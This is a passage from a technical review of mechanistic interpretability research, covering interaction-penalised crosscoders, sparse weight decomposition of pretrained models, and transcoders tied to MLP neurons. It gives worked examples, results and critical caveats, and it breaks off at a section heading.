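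The researchers compared their metric with Shapley–Taylor interaction indices, which separate the effects of single latents from those of pairs. For two latents and a zero bias, the pair effect is ReLU(c_1 + c_2) − ReLU(c_1) − ReLU(c_2), which is 0 in the first case and −1 in the second. The work needed to calculate these indices exactly grows exponentially with the number of latents, so the researchers used sampling. Ablations based on the two methods gave similar results, and the penalty shifted the neurons' outputs from pair effects to single effects. The metric therefore seems to track real interactions reasonably well on average, though it can be wrong about a particular pair.

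### Results on a small story model

The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer language model that writes simple English stories on request. The crosscoder read and reconstructed activations at 17 points before and after the attention and MLP layers. It had 1,536 latents, twice the number of dimensions in the residual stream, and an average of 20 were active per token. Each training run took less than three hours on an A40 graphics card.

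Without the penalty, the dominant latent supplied about 30 percent of the total absolute contribution at an average neuron. The penalty could raise this share to 60 percent with almost no increase in reconstruction loss. At λ = 1,000, the share was about 80 percent and reconstruction loss was around 20 percent higher. At λ = 2,000, the share was 92 percent and the loss was 25 percent higher.

The first part of this result is the most encouraging. If the share can double with almost no drawback, much of the overlap in the standard crosscoder was unnecessary for reconstructing the activations. Ordinary training did not penalise that overlap.

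To test whether the dominant latents also matter for the model's predictions, the researchers ablated contributions at the neurons of one MLP layer at a time. They measured the result with fidelity, which is loss recovered with zero ablation of that layer's latents as the worst case. In the second layer, they found:

- Removing the dominant latent at every neuron lowered fidelity three times as much as removing the second largest when there was no penalty, and eight times as much at λ = 200.
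- Keeping only the dominant latent preserved 10 percent of the crosscoder's recovered loss without the penalty, and 63 percent at λ = 200.
- At λ = 1,000, removing the dominant latent lowered fidelity by 0.38, while removing the second largest lowered it by only 0.01.

The dominant latent can differ between neurons and between tokens, so keeping one latent per neuron can still keep more than one per layer. The 63 percent is a share of what the whole crosscoder recovers at λ = 200. If that crosscoder recovered 80 percent of the loss, for instance, the dominant latents alone would recover about 50 percent.

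This matters more at higher penalties. At λ = 1,000, the full crosscoder had half the second-layer fidelity of the unpenalised one, although its reconstruction loss was only about 20 percent higher. A penalty of 200 looks like a much better compromise than the headline figures for 80 and 92 percent suggest.

Fidelity also fell with depth in all the crosscoders, even with every latent in place. It averaged more than 0.9 in the first layer and 0.13 in the last. Part of the fall could come from how the score is calculated, if ablating the last layer barely raises the loss. Even so, the good scores in early layers don't carry over to the whole network.

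### Larger models and a case where the penalty fails

The researchers also measured the trade-off between concentration and reconstruction on Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, and found similar curves. They describe this range of sizes as three orders of magnitude, but the largest model is about 70 times the size of the smallest. The trade-off was also similar in TinyStories models with up to 124 million parameters and in crosscoders with eight latents per dimension.

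These checks show that the penalty can concentrate contributions in larger models, but they don't show how much of those models' predictions a single latent per neuron preserves. The gap between reconstruction and fidelity at λ = 1,000 is a reason not to assume that the ablation results also hold for them. Even the widest dictionaries were narrow compared with those of Jacobian SAEs, which had at least 32 latents per dimension.

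In a transformer trained on modular addition, reconstruction loss rose sharply once the penalty pushed the dominant share past 60 percent. This network represents numbers as waves, and each neuron receives at least a sine and a cosine component, which carry different information.

The failure is useful because it suggests that the penalty can't hide every real interaction. When a neuron's function is to combine two features, forcing one of them out causes a large error. The failure also means that a high dominant share is not a suitable goal for every network. TinyStories-33M may be an unusually favourable test because its neurons are easier to interpret than those of larger language models.

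### Are the latents still interpretable?

The researchers ran an automated interpretability test in which GPT-4o wrote the explanations and judged which of 25 newly sampled tokens fitted each one. GPT-4o recognised 88 percent of the activating tokens and correctly rejected 92 percent of the others for the crosscoder with λ = 1,000, compared with 90 and 91 percent for the standard crosscoder.

By this measure, the penalty leaves the latents about as interpretable as before. But the test uses each latent's strongest activations, with five tokens of context on either side, so a latent for one word in one kind of sentence can easily pass. The penalised crosscoder in this test is also the one with half the fidelity, so readable latents don't guarantee that the crosscoder keeps the information the model uses.

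The paper's lists of similar latents suggest that the penalty may also produce more near-duplicate latents. In the penalised crosscoder, 14 pairs of latents had a cosine similarity above 0.95, compared with one pair in the standard crosscoder. The most similar pair, at 0.9992, is a latent for the comma after "Once upon a time" and another for the comma after "One day".

These near-duplicates may arise because the penalty discourages shared latents. A standard crosscoder can represent each comma with a general comma latent and a second latent for the context. Both would drive many of the same neurons, so the penalty favours using one latent per context to represent everything about the comma. Drori found this feature splitting when he trained connection masks, and it could increase the number of connections needed to describe the model across many texts.

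In the extreme case, one latent could dominate nearly every neuron on a token. The crosscoder would then mostly sort tokens into 1,536 types, and the dominant share would be high but wouldn't show which features the MLP combines. The researchers could check for this by counting the latents that dominate at least one neuron on each token, but they don't report that number.

They also used the metric to group related latents and to look for signs of a hidden trigger in a deliberately altered model.

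### Neurons and connections between latents

The researchers call their penalised crosscoders computationally sparse, meaning that each neuron responds mainly to one latent on a given token. This differs from having few connections between latents, and either property can occur without the other.

Suppose latents A and B have activations 3 and 2. Neuron 1 receives A + B and neuron 2 receives A − B, so with ReLU and no bias they output 5 and 1. One output latent is half the sum of these outputs, or 3, and another is half their difference, or 2. As long as both neurons stay on, the first output latent depends only on A and the second only on B. The Jacobian is as sparse as possible, but the share of the dominant latent, A, is only 60 percent at both neurons.

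The opposite can happen too. If latent A alone drives 100 neurons, each of them has a dominant share of 100 percent. But the neurons can write in 100 different directions, so A may affect hundreds of latents in a later dictionary, and the interaction penalty does not limit how many.

A crosscoder also lacks separate input and output latents for each layer. The kind used here calculates its latents from activations at all 17 points, including points after the MLP, and decodes the same list u at every point, so they can't represent the MLP as turning one set of features into another. A low interaction score means the MLP's response to several latents is close to the sum of its responses to each one alone. That would make a circuit easier to analyse but doesn't identify the circuit's connections.

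The number of neurons also limits how readable such a description can be in practice. Each layer of TinyStories-Instruct-33M has 3,072 neurons if its MLP is the usual four times as wide as the residual stream. Even with only one dominant latent at each neuron, there would be 3,072 links between latents and neurons per token and layer.

### Why there is no useful bound for a whole model

The researchers say their error bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but would be vacuous for a full model. A vacuous bound is true but useless, such as a proof that accuracy is at least 0 percent.

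One reason is that errors grow from layer to layer. If each layer adds an error of 0.1 and can double the error it receives, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two, 1.5 after four and about 410 after 12. Real errors may never grow this much, but the proof has to allow for it because K_ℓ describes the worst case.

Bounds on the total error within a layer are pessimistic in the same way. Suppose each of 3,072 neurons causes an error vector of length 0.01. If the vectors point in random directions, their sum typically has a length of about 0.55. A proof that uses only their lengths must allow for all of them pointing the same way, which gives 30.7. Gross and colleagues had already found that this kind of structureless error was a main obstacle in their much smaller models. Gross told Filan that projects he was advising were trying to fine-tune networks to suppress such noise.

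The penalty shrinks the neglected contributions but doesn't remove them, and it covers only one source of error. The proof also needs bounds for layer normalisation and attention. For attention, the researchers split the score between two tokens into a sum over pairs of latents, one at each token. In an example text, one pair had a much stronger effect than any other. This gives some hope that attention interactions are sparse too, but the researchers haven't derived a complete bound from this idea.

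Another gap is that the experiments choose each neuron's dominant latent separately for every token. A proof that did the same would need to repeat that work across the whole dataset. The researchers expect that patterns shared by many tokens could reduce the work, but they have not shown how.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a narrower result, an upper bound on the error that an SAE or transcoder can make on any activation within a chosen region. The exact maximum is usually too hard to calculate. The region covers activations from altered versions of a sentence, such as ones with synonyms. For GPT-2, the bounds were higher in later layers. Deliberate attempts to find large errors also succeeded more there, so looser bounds don't fully explain the increase. Fine-tuning one SAE to make verification easier lowered its bound by about 90 percent,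 which supports including a proof's error terms in training. But their verifier can't yet follow a set of inputs through a full model, so they construct a separate region at each layer.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) provides guarantees for attention, which the crosscoder proof lacks. For example, its method can certify that the tokens a head attends to most stay the same when the input changes within set limits. These guarantees hold only near a particular input, so they don't give the bound on average performance over a dataset that a compact proof requires.

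## Sparse factorisation of pretrained weights (August 2026)

Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD) rewrites a dense weight matrix from an existing language model as the product of two sparse ones. A set of intermediate units connects the two matrices, and researchers can keep or remove these units as they would the latents of a transcoder. SWD doesn't require training a new language model, unlike the weight-sparse pretraining of Gao and colleagues, which takes a lot of compute. Tests in August 2026 covered GPT2-small and Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters.

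### Two sparse factors

A weight matrix W turns an input vector h with d_in entries into an output hW with d_out entries. SWD looks for a d_in × m matrix A and an m × d_out matrix B that solve

minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖²

subject to ‖A‖₀ + ‖B‖₀ ≤ K

where ‖·‖₀ counts nonzero entries. K is therefore a single budget for both factors. The developers set it through a sparsity level s, with K equal to (1 − s) times the number of weights in W.

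Unit i reads the inputs with the weights in column i of A and writes to the outputs with the weights in row i of B. Its activation is z_i = h · A_i, and it adds z_i B_i to the output. Each nonzero entry in the column is a read edge, and each nonzero entry in the row is a write edge.

SWD normally sets m to the smaller of d_in and d_out, so, like the local interaction basis, it has no more units than the layer has dimensions. The units are linear and the objective does not push their activations to zero, so most are usually active. Their weights are sparse, whereas a transcoder has dense weights but few active latents.

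The objective averages over calibration activations, which are the inputs the matrix receives on ordinary text. These determine how much each weight error matters. If one input is typically about 10 and another about 0.1, an error of 0.1 in a weight on the first changes the output by about 1, while an error of 1 in a weight on the second changes it by only about 0.1. The solver uses the activations only through the matrix G, the average of hᵀh.

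### A factorisation by hand

Take a matrix with four inputs (rows) and four outputs (columns):

W = [[2, 4, 2, 0.1], [1, 2, 1, 0], [1, 2, 4, 3], [0, 0, 6, 6]]

It has 13 nonzero weights. Two units reproduce almost all of it:

A = [[2, 0], [1, 0], [1, 1], [0, 2]]

B = [[1, 2, 1, 0], [0, 0, 3, 3]]

Unit 1 reads from inputs 1, 2 and 3 and writes to outputs 1, 2 and 3, so it has six edges. Unit 2 reads from inputs 3 and 4 and writes to outputs 3 and 4, so it has four. The product AB equals W except that the 0.1 in the corner becomes zero.

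For the input (1, 0, 1, 1), both units have activation 3. Unit 1 adds (3, 6, 3, 0) to the output and unit 2 adds (0, 0, 9, 9), for a total of (3, 6, 12, 9). The original matrix gives (3, 6, 12, 9.1). Setting unit 2 to zero would remove 9 of the 12 at output 3, which is the kind of effect a circuit test measures.

### The alternating solver

Finding the best pair of sparse factors exactly is computationally infeasible. SWD borrows an approximate method from Boža and Macko (2024), in *Two Sparse Matrices Are Better Than One*, who developed it to compress networks. It works as follows:

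1. Rescale W using the diagonal of G, so that errors on typically large inputs count for more.
2. Start with the square factor equal to the identity matrix and the other equal to the rescaled W with its smallest entries removed.
3. Hold one factor fixed and improve the other.
4. Swap their roles and repeat, 40 times for GPT2-small or 8 times for the Qwen matrices.
5. Fix the positions of the nonzero entries and refit the values in one factor.

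Step 3 uses ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers. It keeps two copies of the factor, one that fits the data and one that obeys the budget, and gradually forces them to agree. Without calibration weighting, the update of B for a fixed A is

B ← (AᵀA + ρI)⁻¹ (AᵀW + ρ(Z − U))

Z ← the largest entries of B + U, with the others set to zero

U ← U + B − Z

Z is the sparse copy, U is the running sum of the differences between the two copies, and ρ sets how strongly the solver pushes them to match. The solver starts with a small ρ and raises it over the iterations. According to slides from Matfyz Connections (2025), this avoids solving the problem too hard in the first steps, and later rounds start from the previous solution.

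The matrix above shows why refitting should follow thresholding. With A fixed, ordinary least squares gives output 4 a weight of 2.993 from unit 2 and 0.034 from unit 1. If B can keep only five entries, thresholding removes the smaller weight, and refitting then changes the remaining one from 2.993 to 3.

### Matching transcoders on one matrix

The main comparison replaces only the second matrix of one MLP, which maps the neurons' activations to the residual stream. This is an unusual use of a transcoder, because Dunefsky and colleagues designed theirs to replace whole MLPs, and this matrix is already linear.

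The other baseline comes from Goodfire's *Interpreting LM Parameters*, which introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). VPD splits a model's weights into simple components, only a few of which are needed on any input. The original version trains these components to preserve the model's final predictions. After 1.6 billion tokens of training on GPT2-small, its cross-entropy was still too far from that of the other methods for a fair comparison of circuits. The SWD paper therefore used an adapted version that trains the components to reproduce the matrix's output, so its circuit results don't apply to the original VPD.

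*Sparse Weight Decomposition*, the developers' code release, sets the rule for a fair match: every replacement should have a cross-entropy within 0.001 of the others'. These are the increases over the original model, with the number of tokens used in brackets:

| Model | SWD, s = 0.5 | Narrower transcoder | Wider transcoder | Adapted VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 0.0009 (16,384) | 0.0005 (2.0M) | 0.0010 (2.0M) | 0.0009 (4.2M) |
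| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0007 (2,048) | 0.0015 (25.2M) | 0.0012 (25.2M) | 0.0009 (16.8M) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.0004 (2,048) | 0.0004 (134.2M) | 0.0007 (67.1M) | 0.0018 (200.0M) |

SWD used less than 1 percent of the baselines' data in every row, partly because it starts from the trained weights, while a transcoder has to learn new ones. But the sparser setting, s = 0.75, used about a million tokens on the Qwen models, more than 1 percent of what several baselines used. Token counts also don't measure compute, since the solver and gradient training do different amounts of work per token.

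On Qwen3.5-27B, the wider transcoder and the adapted VPD fall outside the 0.001 rule when compared with SWD. The rule is also hard to interpret without knowing how much removing the entire matrix would raise the loss.

### Units, edges and the size of a circuit

The GPT2-small tests covered four tasks: completing a range of years (the greater-than task), naming the right person in sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" (indirect object identification, or IOI), choosing a gendered pronoun, and predicting the next argument name in a Python docstring. The Qwen tests omitted the greater-than task.

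For each task, let g be the score of the correct answer minus the score of a wrong one. The developers rank the units by

average of max(0, z_i ∂g/∂z_i)

and keep the top k. Sufficiency is g with all other units at their averages, divided by g with every unit in place. Necessity is the fall in g when only the top k are at their averages. The developers then find the smallest circuit that reaches each target, in units and in edges.

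On GPT2-small, SWD at s = 0.5 generally reached the targets with fewer units and far fewer edges than the transcoders and the adapted VPD. The trend was the same on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B. With zero ablation, in SWD at s = 0.75, the greater-than circuit needed 12,303 edges to retain the full score, whereas in the narrower transcoder it needed 184,320, about 15 times as many.

Most of this difference comes from the way the developers count edges. A transcoder latent has a dense encoder vector and a dense decoder vector, so selecting one always costs d_in + d_out edges. SWD has a fixed total, which its units share. The sizes of the factors give these averages for the GPT2-small matrix:

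| Unit | Read edges | Write edges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder latent | 3,072 | 768 | 3,840 |
| SWD unit, s = 0.5 | 1,344 | 192 | 1,536 |
| SWD unit, s = 0.75 | 576 | 192 | 768 |
| Original MLP neuron | 1 | 768 | 769 |

(The figures use the developers' definition of s. *Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints*, which describes the released factors, instead defines s as the share of zeros across A and B, and that would make the two SWD totals 25 percent higher.)

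The transcoder's 184,320 edges come from exactly 48 latents, and SWD's 12,303 edges are equivalent to about 16 units of average size. So SWD needs about a third as many units, each with a fifth as many edges. Only the smaller number of units is evidence that SWD's units fit the task better, because the number of edges per unit was fixed before the task was considered. Even this threefold advantage needs a caveat, because SWD at s = 0.75 raised the model's loss by 0.0083, about 16 times as much as this transcoder did.

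Counting raw weights also penalises transcoders for weights that nobody inspects one by one. Researchers interpret a latent from the texts that activate it and from its connections to other latents. An SWD edge leads to a neuron or a residual channel, which may itself respond to several unrelated concepts, so a unit with 768 such edges is hardly easier to interpret than a latent with 3,840 weights.

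Sparse weights don't guarantee sparse connections between units either. If one unit writes to 192 of the 768 residual channels and a later unit reads from 192, they would share about 48 channels if the channels were chosen at random. Their virtual weight would then be a sum of about 48 products, which will almost never be zero. SWD limits the links between units and residual channels, whereas Drori's masks remove links between latents.

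Comparison with the original neurons would be a better test of the edge count. The developers do not appear to have included them. Any matrix W can be factorised as I × W, where I is the identity. This factorisation reproduces W exactly, needs no data, and makes each unit one MLP neuron with a single read edge. On the greater-than task, 16 neurons would have 12,304 edges, almost the same number as the SWD circuit. Neurons could plausibly do well, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that they are as sparse a basis as SAEs.

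SWD's edge advantage is less clear when the transcoder is used in its usual role, replacing a whole MLP. For this comparison, SWD factorised both MLP matrices and kept the original nonlinearity between them. SWD often needed fewer edges for the same necessity, but the transcoder was competitive in several comparisons of sufficiency and of units. Each transcoder latent here reads from 768 channels and writes to 768, a total of 1,536 edges, which is also the average for an SWD unit in the second matrix at s = 0.5. SWD's built-in advantage in edges per unit is therefore mostly gone, which may explain the mixed results.

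Both sufficiency and circuit size can look too good in the single-matrix tests, because the rest of the language model stays in place. If the chosen matrix matters little for a task, keeping only three of its units will preserve nearly all of the score, and removing all of them might too. The necessity results are more informative, since ablating a circuit in an unimportant matrix can't cause a large fall in the score. The ranking also ignores units that work against the correct answer, and ablating those can raise the score. For similar reasons, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* warned against judging circuits only by size and task performance.

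### Exact factors that are not sparse

SWD might find small circuits only because it splits a matrix into units, not because the factors are sparse. To test this, the developers also split the GPT2-small matrix into dense factors that reproduce it exactly, using two methods. One was the singular value decomposition (SVD), which orders directions by how strongly the matrix acts on them. The other used ten sets of random perpendicular directions.

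Both needed more edges than SWD for the same sufficiency or necessity. The developers conclude that this comparison isolates the contribution of sparse weights. But each dense unit has 3,840 edges by construction, so dense units would need more edges even if each were twice as useful as an SWD unit at s = 0.5.

The unit counts are a fairer comparison. SWD needed fewer units in most cases, so sparse factors seem to concentrate a task in fewer places. However, SVD and the random directions were competitive on IOI and at low levels of necessity on the docstring task. There is no reason to expect a random basis to line up with the model's concepts. If it can match SWD on a task, a low unit count on that task is weak evidence that the units are meaningful.

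### Factorising without data

A second version of SWD uses no text at all. It replaces G with the identity matrix and minimises

‖W − AB‖²

with the same budget. At s = 0.75, the relative error in the weights was 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the calibrated version. The calibrated version nevertheless preserved the model's predictions better when the factors were very sparse, because it spent its budget on directions that real activations use.

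Circuits from the version without data varied a lot in size. At s = 0.375, three units preserved 96.2 percent of the score on the docstring task, but the greater-than task took 256 of the 768 units to reach 98.6 percent. At an average of 1,920 edges per unit, those 256 units would have about 490,000 edges. The gendered pronoun task had the fewest small circuits with high sufficiency.

This version could be useful for studying how a model changes during training, because researchers could factorise every saved copy of the weights without collecting activations each time. The developers suggest this but leave it to future work.

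### Replacing all 48 matrices of GPT2-small

Errors build up when SWD replaces every attention and MLP matrix in the model. With 26.8 million nonzero entries, about 32 percent of the number of weights in the original matrices, the loss was 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero values on 16.4 million tokens, without adding or moving any edges, reduced the loss to 3.44.

They compared this with a model of the same size that they had pretrained with sparse weights. That model had almost exactly the same number of nonzero weights and a loss of 3.45 after 2.88 billion tokens. SWD and its fine-tuning used 20.6 million tokens in total, or 0.7 percent as many. That count excludes the pretraining of GPT2-small, the dense model SWD started from, so it is a fair estimate of the extra data needed once a dense model exists.

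The sparse model is also a poor proxy for the ones OpenAI studied. Its training stopped after 2.88 billion of a planned 5 billion tokens, when about 32 percent of its weights were still nonzero, compared with about 0.1 percent in OpenAI's sparsest models.

The two models had circuits of broadly similar size on the greater-than and pronoun tasks. On IOI and the docstring task, removing the sparse model's circuits barely affected performance or even improved it, while removing the SWD circuits still hurt it. The sparse model may simply not have learned these tasks. Its candidate units were also limited to MLP neurons, whereas GPT2-small solves IOI largely through attention.

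*Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints* reports that the fine-tuned model's loss of 3.44 is still 0.151 above that of dense GPT2-small. This gap is more than 100 times the increase from replacing one matrix at s = 0.5, although the paper warns that the two figures come from different evaluations. Fine-tuning also trained the replacement to predict text, not to match GPT2-small, so a better loss could come from a computation that the original does not use, though the fixed edges and very low learning rate limit how far the replacement can drift.

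### Are the units interpretable?

The evidence on this is limited. For the greater-than task, the developers ranked 9,208 units from the output matrices of all 12 MLPs and showed the top two in each of three layers. GPT-5.5 labelled each of these six units based on the 20 passages that most activated that unit. Four labels concerned numbers, quantities or measurements, which fits a task about years. Of the other two, one concerned punctuation and the other species names.

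The passages came from only 2,048 tokens of Wikipedia text, and many of the published examples are about lobsters. "Published in 1758" appears for two different units, and the species unit fires on fragments of "Homarus americanus". A unit that seems to represent measurements in such a small sample could respond to many other things in a larger one. Nobody rated the units blind or compared them with transcoder latents, as Dunefsky and colleagues did when they compared transcoders with SAEs.

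Two other experiments show that single units can have specific effects. In one attention head, removing one unit shifted attention towards the first word of the sentence and changed one attention probability by 0.775. The developers chose this as the clearest case from 2,160 combinations of prompt, head and pair of units. In the other experiment, they used the input weights of one unit to edit GPT2-small so that it more strongly preferred "down" over "left" as the opposite of "up". This edit disturbed seven unrelated prompts less than a standard fine-tuning method did, but an edit built directly from the prompt's activations, which needs no factorisation, worked even better.

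Units in the first matrix of an MLP also interact through the nonlinearity, so their combined effect isn't the sum of their separate effects. Among 8,128 pairs of strong units in one layer, the typical interaction was about 9 percent as large as the units' separate effects, and the largest was 22 percent.

The factorisation may not be unique either. A different starting point, calibration set or budget could produce different units with different edges. The developers acknowledge this and describe the circuits as specific to a task and a procedure. Factorising the same matrix several times and checking which units recur would test for uniqueness, and each factorisation needs only a few thousand tokens.

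## Transcoders tied to the original neurons (October 2026)

Researchers train transcoders because they expect learned latents to be easier to interpret than neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many of these latents closely copy single neurons. They also tried to train the remaining latents to each combine only a few neurons. This approach ties each latent to neurons the model already has, whereas sparse weight decomposition factorises the weight matrices into new units.

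Earlier comparisons may have underrated neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that circuits of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, which Marks and colleagues had used as "neurons". With a more accurate method of ranking neurons, about 200 were enough for nearly perfect scores on subject-verb agreement.

### Using neurons as a narrow transcoder

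When a neuron in a gated MLP has a large positive gate value g_i = w_gate · x, its activation a_i is roughly g_i u_i, where u_i = w_up · x. Its gradient is then

∇a_i ≈ u_i w_gate + g_i w_up

The gradient is 4(w_up + w_gate) when g and u are both 4, and 4(w_up − w_gate) when g is 4 and u is −4. A strongly active neuron therefore responds mainly to one of two directions, depending on the sign of its activation. Shabalin and Piotrowski count each sign as a separate unit, so the 10,240 neurons in one layer of Gemma 3 4B become 20,480 units. Each unit's encoder is one of these directions, and its decoder is the neuron's output vector with the matching sign.

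They then keep the k largest activations on each token, with k usually between 32 and 128, and set the rest to zero. The pruned MLP works like a TopK transcoder with a small dictionary, and it needs no training.

### Latents that copy neurons

A neuron feature is a transcoder latent whose encoder and decoder both have a high cosine similarity to those of the same neuron. The researchers use a cutoff of 0.6 or 0.7 because neuron features form a separate cluster above it in most transcoders.

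They looked for neuron features in 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. With a cutoff of 0.7, neuron features made up 4 to 31 percent of the dictionary in the second half of each model, but 14 to 59 percent of active latents. Their share of active latents is usually larger because they fire, on average, more than ten times as often as other latents. The paper states that neuron features account for over half of late-layer activations, but at this cutoff that is true of only seven of the 13 transcoders.

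*Sparse MLP Distillation* had described the same effect in a wider MLP trained to imitate a model's own, where some units became "neuron simulators".

The encoder cutoff seems reasonable. Shabalin and Piotrowski took a sample of latents whose decoders closely matched a neuron's and tested how well the neuron's activation predicted whether the latent would fire. They measured this with AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The median AUC was above 0.97 when the latent's and neuron's encoders had a similarity of at least 0.7, and below 0.67 otherwise.

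A case study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B suggests that transcoder latents that copy neurons matter for accuracy, and that other latents may matter too. Setting 28 neurons to zero lowered accuracy from 94.3 to 23.6 percent, and removing 87 related transcoder latents lowered it to 30.6 percent. Removing only the 63 latents most similar to neurons left accuracy at 75.2 percent. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and the researchers consider them artefacts of training. But they may be a backup for the 63, because removing both groups lowered accuracy by about 45 points more than removing the 63 alone.

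### Jacobian alignment

Jacobian alignment measures whether a transcoder responds to small changes in its input in the same way as the MLP. It is the cosine similarity of their Jacobians, treating each table of derivatives as one long vector:

alignment = Σ_ij J_MLP,ij J_TC,ij / (‖J_MLP‖ ‖J_TC‖)

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues used this measure to compare transcoders with another kind of MLP replacement. The measure compares two Jacobians, whereas the penalty in Jacobian SAEs makes a single Jacobian sparser.

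With encoder vector e_f and decoder vector d_f for latent f, a transcoder's Jacobian on one token is

J_TC = Σ d_f e_fᵀ, summed over active latents

Researchers can therefore calculate the alignment of any group of latents separately. Suppose the MLP's Jacobian is [[2, 0], [0, 1]]. A latent that contributes [[2, 0], [0, 0]] has an alignment of 0.89. If a second latent adds [[0, 1], [0, 0]], a connection the MLP does not have, the two latents together have an alignment of 0.80.

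On Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured an alignment of about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about 0.3 for the neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for the remaining latents. Nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP's derivatives came from the features copied from neurons.

Even a perfect transcoder would score below 1, because a Jacobian built from k latents has rank at most k, and the rank of the MLP's Jacobian can be much higher. But this limit does not explain the whole shortfall, because in late layers, pruned neurons with the same number of active units scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues had also found that transcoders seemed to become less faithful as they grew.

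This is evidence that most latents use a different mechanism from the MLP, a concern Olah (2025) calls mechanistic faithfulness. He considers whether matching Jacobians might help. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared only derivatives, not the effects of large changes to a latent.

Cross-layer transcoders may have another problem. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known circuit, that these transcoders can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in two open cross-layer transcoders, latents that wrote more to later layers were less similar to neurons. They call this result preliminary.

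### Results across random seeds

If a latent represents something real in the MLP, it should appear again in a second training run. The researchers trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as recurring if its encoder and decoder both had a similarity above 0.7 to those of a single latent in the other run.

With about 256,000 latents, 20,400 recurred, and 12,600 of these (62 percent) were neuron features. Quadrupling the width to a million latents increased the number that recurred to only 22,000, of which 48 percent were neuron features.

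The result was different for JumpReLU transcoders, which give each latent its own activation threshold instead of keeping a fixed number of latents active. At a width of 262,000, about 67,000 latents recurred, but only 13,000 were neuron features. So most of the recurring latents were not neuron features, and the researchers do not explain them. This contradicts the abstract's claim that only neuron features have a stable correspondence with the MLP.

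Some of the instability in the TopK transcoders probably arises because training didn't move many latents far from their random starting directions, which differ between runs. The encoders of latents other than neuron features still had a median similarity of 0.48 to their starting directions, while those of neuron features had almost no similarity to theirs. In the JumpReLU run that the researchers checked, most live latents had moved a long way.

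### Starting from the neurons

Transcoders can fail to copy neurons even when copying them would be a perfect solution. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP were active at a time. They gave a transcoder the same width and number of active latents. The cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest transcoder latent averaged 0.709, compared with 0.465 for an SAE.

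Starting the latents from the original neurons might help. Neuron initialisation sets each latent's encoder to the encoder direction of a randomly chosen neuron, with 10 percent random noise added so that copies of the same neuron can diverge. The decoder starts at zero, and training then proceeds as usual.

At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, this raised the share of latents whose encoder had a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron from 11 to 92 percent. That increase mostly shows that the encoders stayed close to where they started. The decoder results are more informative because the decoders started at zero. The share of decoders similar to a neuron's decoder rose from 12 to 93 percent.

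But 0.5 is a lenient cutoff. In a version with k = 32, only about 30 percent of latents had both similarities above 0.6. Neuron initialisation also made training converge faster and left fewer dead latents, especially when k was below 64.

### A latent built from three neurons

Some latents that don't copy one neuron seem to combine several. The researchers asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" and found three neurons at layer 22 that were active on the word:

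- Neuron 5039 fires on "red", but also on "transparent" and related words.
- Neuron 7405 fires on many colour words.
- Neuron 10102 fires on "red" and on similar-sounding words such as "ted".

No single neuron represents "red", but a latent that adds them together can. Suppose a latent's encoder gives them weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. With made-up responses along the three neurons' encoder directions, its input would be:

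| Word | 5039 | 7405 | 10102 | Latent's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.0 |
| transparent | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| blue | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| ted | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1.2 |

If the TopK cutoff is 4, the latent fires only on "red". It needs links to three of the MLP's 10,240 neurons, and a researcher could check each one.

The weights are close to those of a real latent from an ordinary TopK transcoder. That latent fires only on "red", and its decoder is roughly 0.49 times the decoder of neuron 5039, plus 0.40 times that of 7405, 0.21 times that of 10102, and 0.18 times that of a fourth neuron. This combination has a cosine similarity of 0.78 to the latent's actual decoder, compared with 0.58 for neuron 5039 alone, but it still leaves about 39 percent of the decoder's squared length unexplained.

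Another way to find such combinations is to factorise neuron activations directly. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) represents activations as sums of features that can be added but not subtracted, where each feature is a sparse combination of neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes this kind of method as competitive with SAEs in small tests but still lacking systematic comparisons at large scale.

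### A parent neuron for every latent

A Neuron Feature Transcoder (NFT) builds the link to neurons into the architecture. Each of the 20,480 signed neurons is the parent of 16 latents, giving 327,680 in total. On each token, the transcoder works in three steps:

1. It finds the 64 neurons with the largest activations.
2. For each of these neurons, it keeps the 4 most active of the 16 latents that belong to the neuron's current sign.
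3. From the 256 remaining latents, it keeps the top 32.

A latent can fire only if its parent is among the 64. One parent's latents can therefore divide its activations into separate concepts, such as "red" and "transparent" for neuron 5039.

The encoder also includes the parent's direction:

ẽ_j = e_j + s_j (w_up ± w_gate)

where e_j and s_j are learned, and w_up and w_gate belong to the parent. Almost all the resulting encoders are strongly aligned with a neuron. The decoders are free, and 44 percent of them had a similarity above 0.6 to a neuron's.

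Since only the latents of 64 neurons can be active, the transcoder can skip most of the encoder's calculations. Shabalin and Piotrowski estimate a theoretical speedup of about 160 times (10,240 neurons divided by 64). The practical limit was about 2 times, because moving the weights through memory takes most of the time.

### Rewarding combinations of a few neurons

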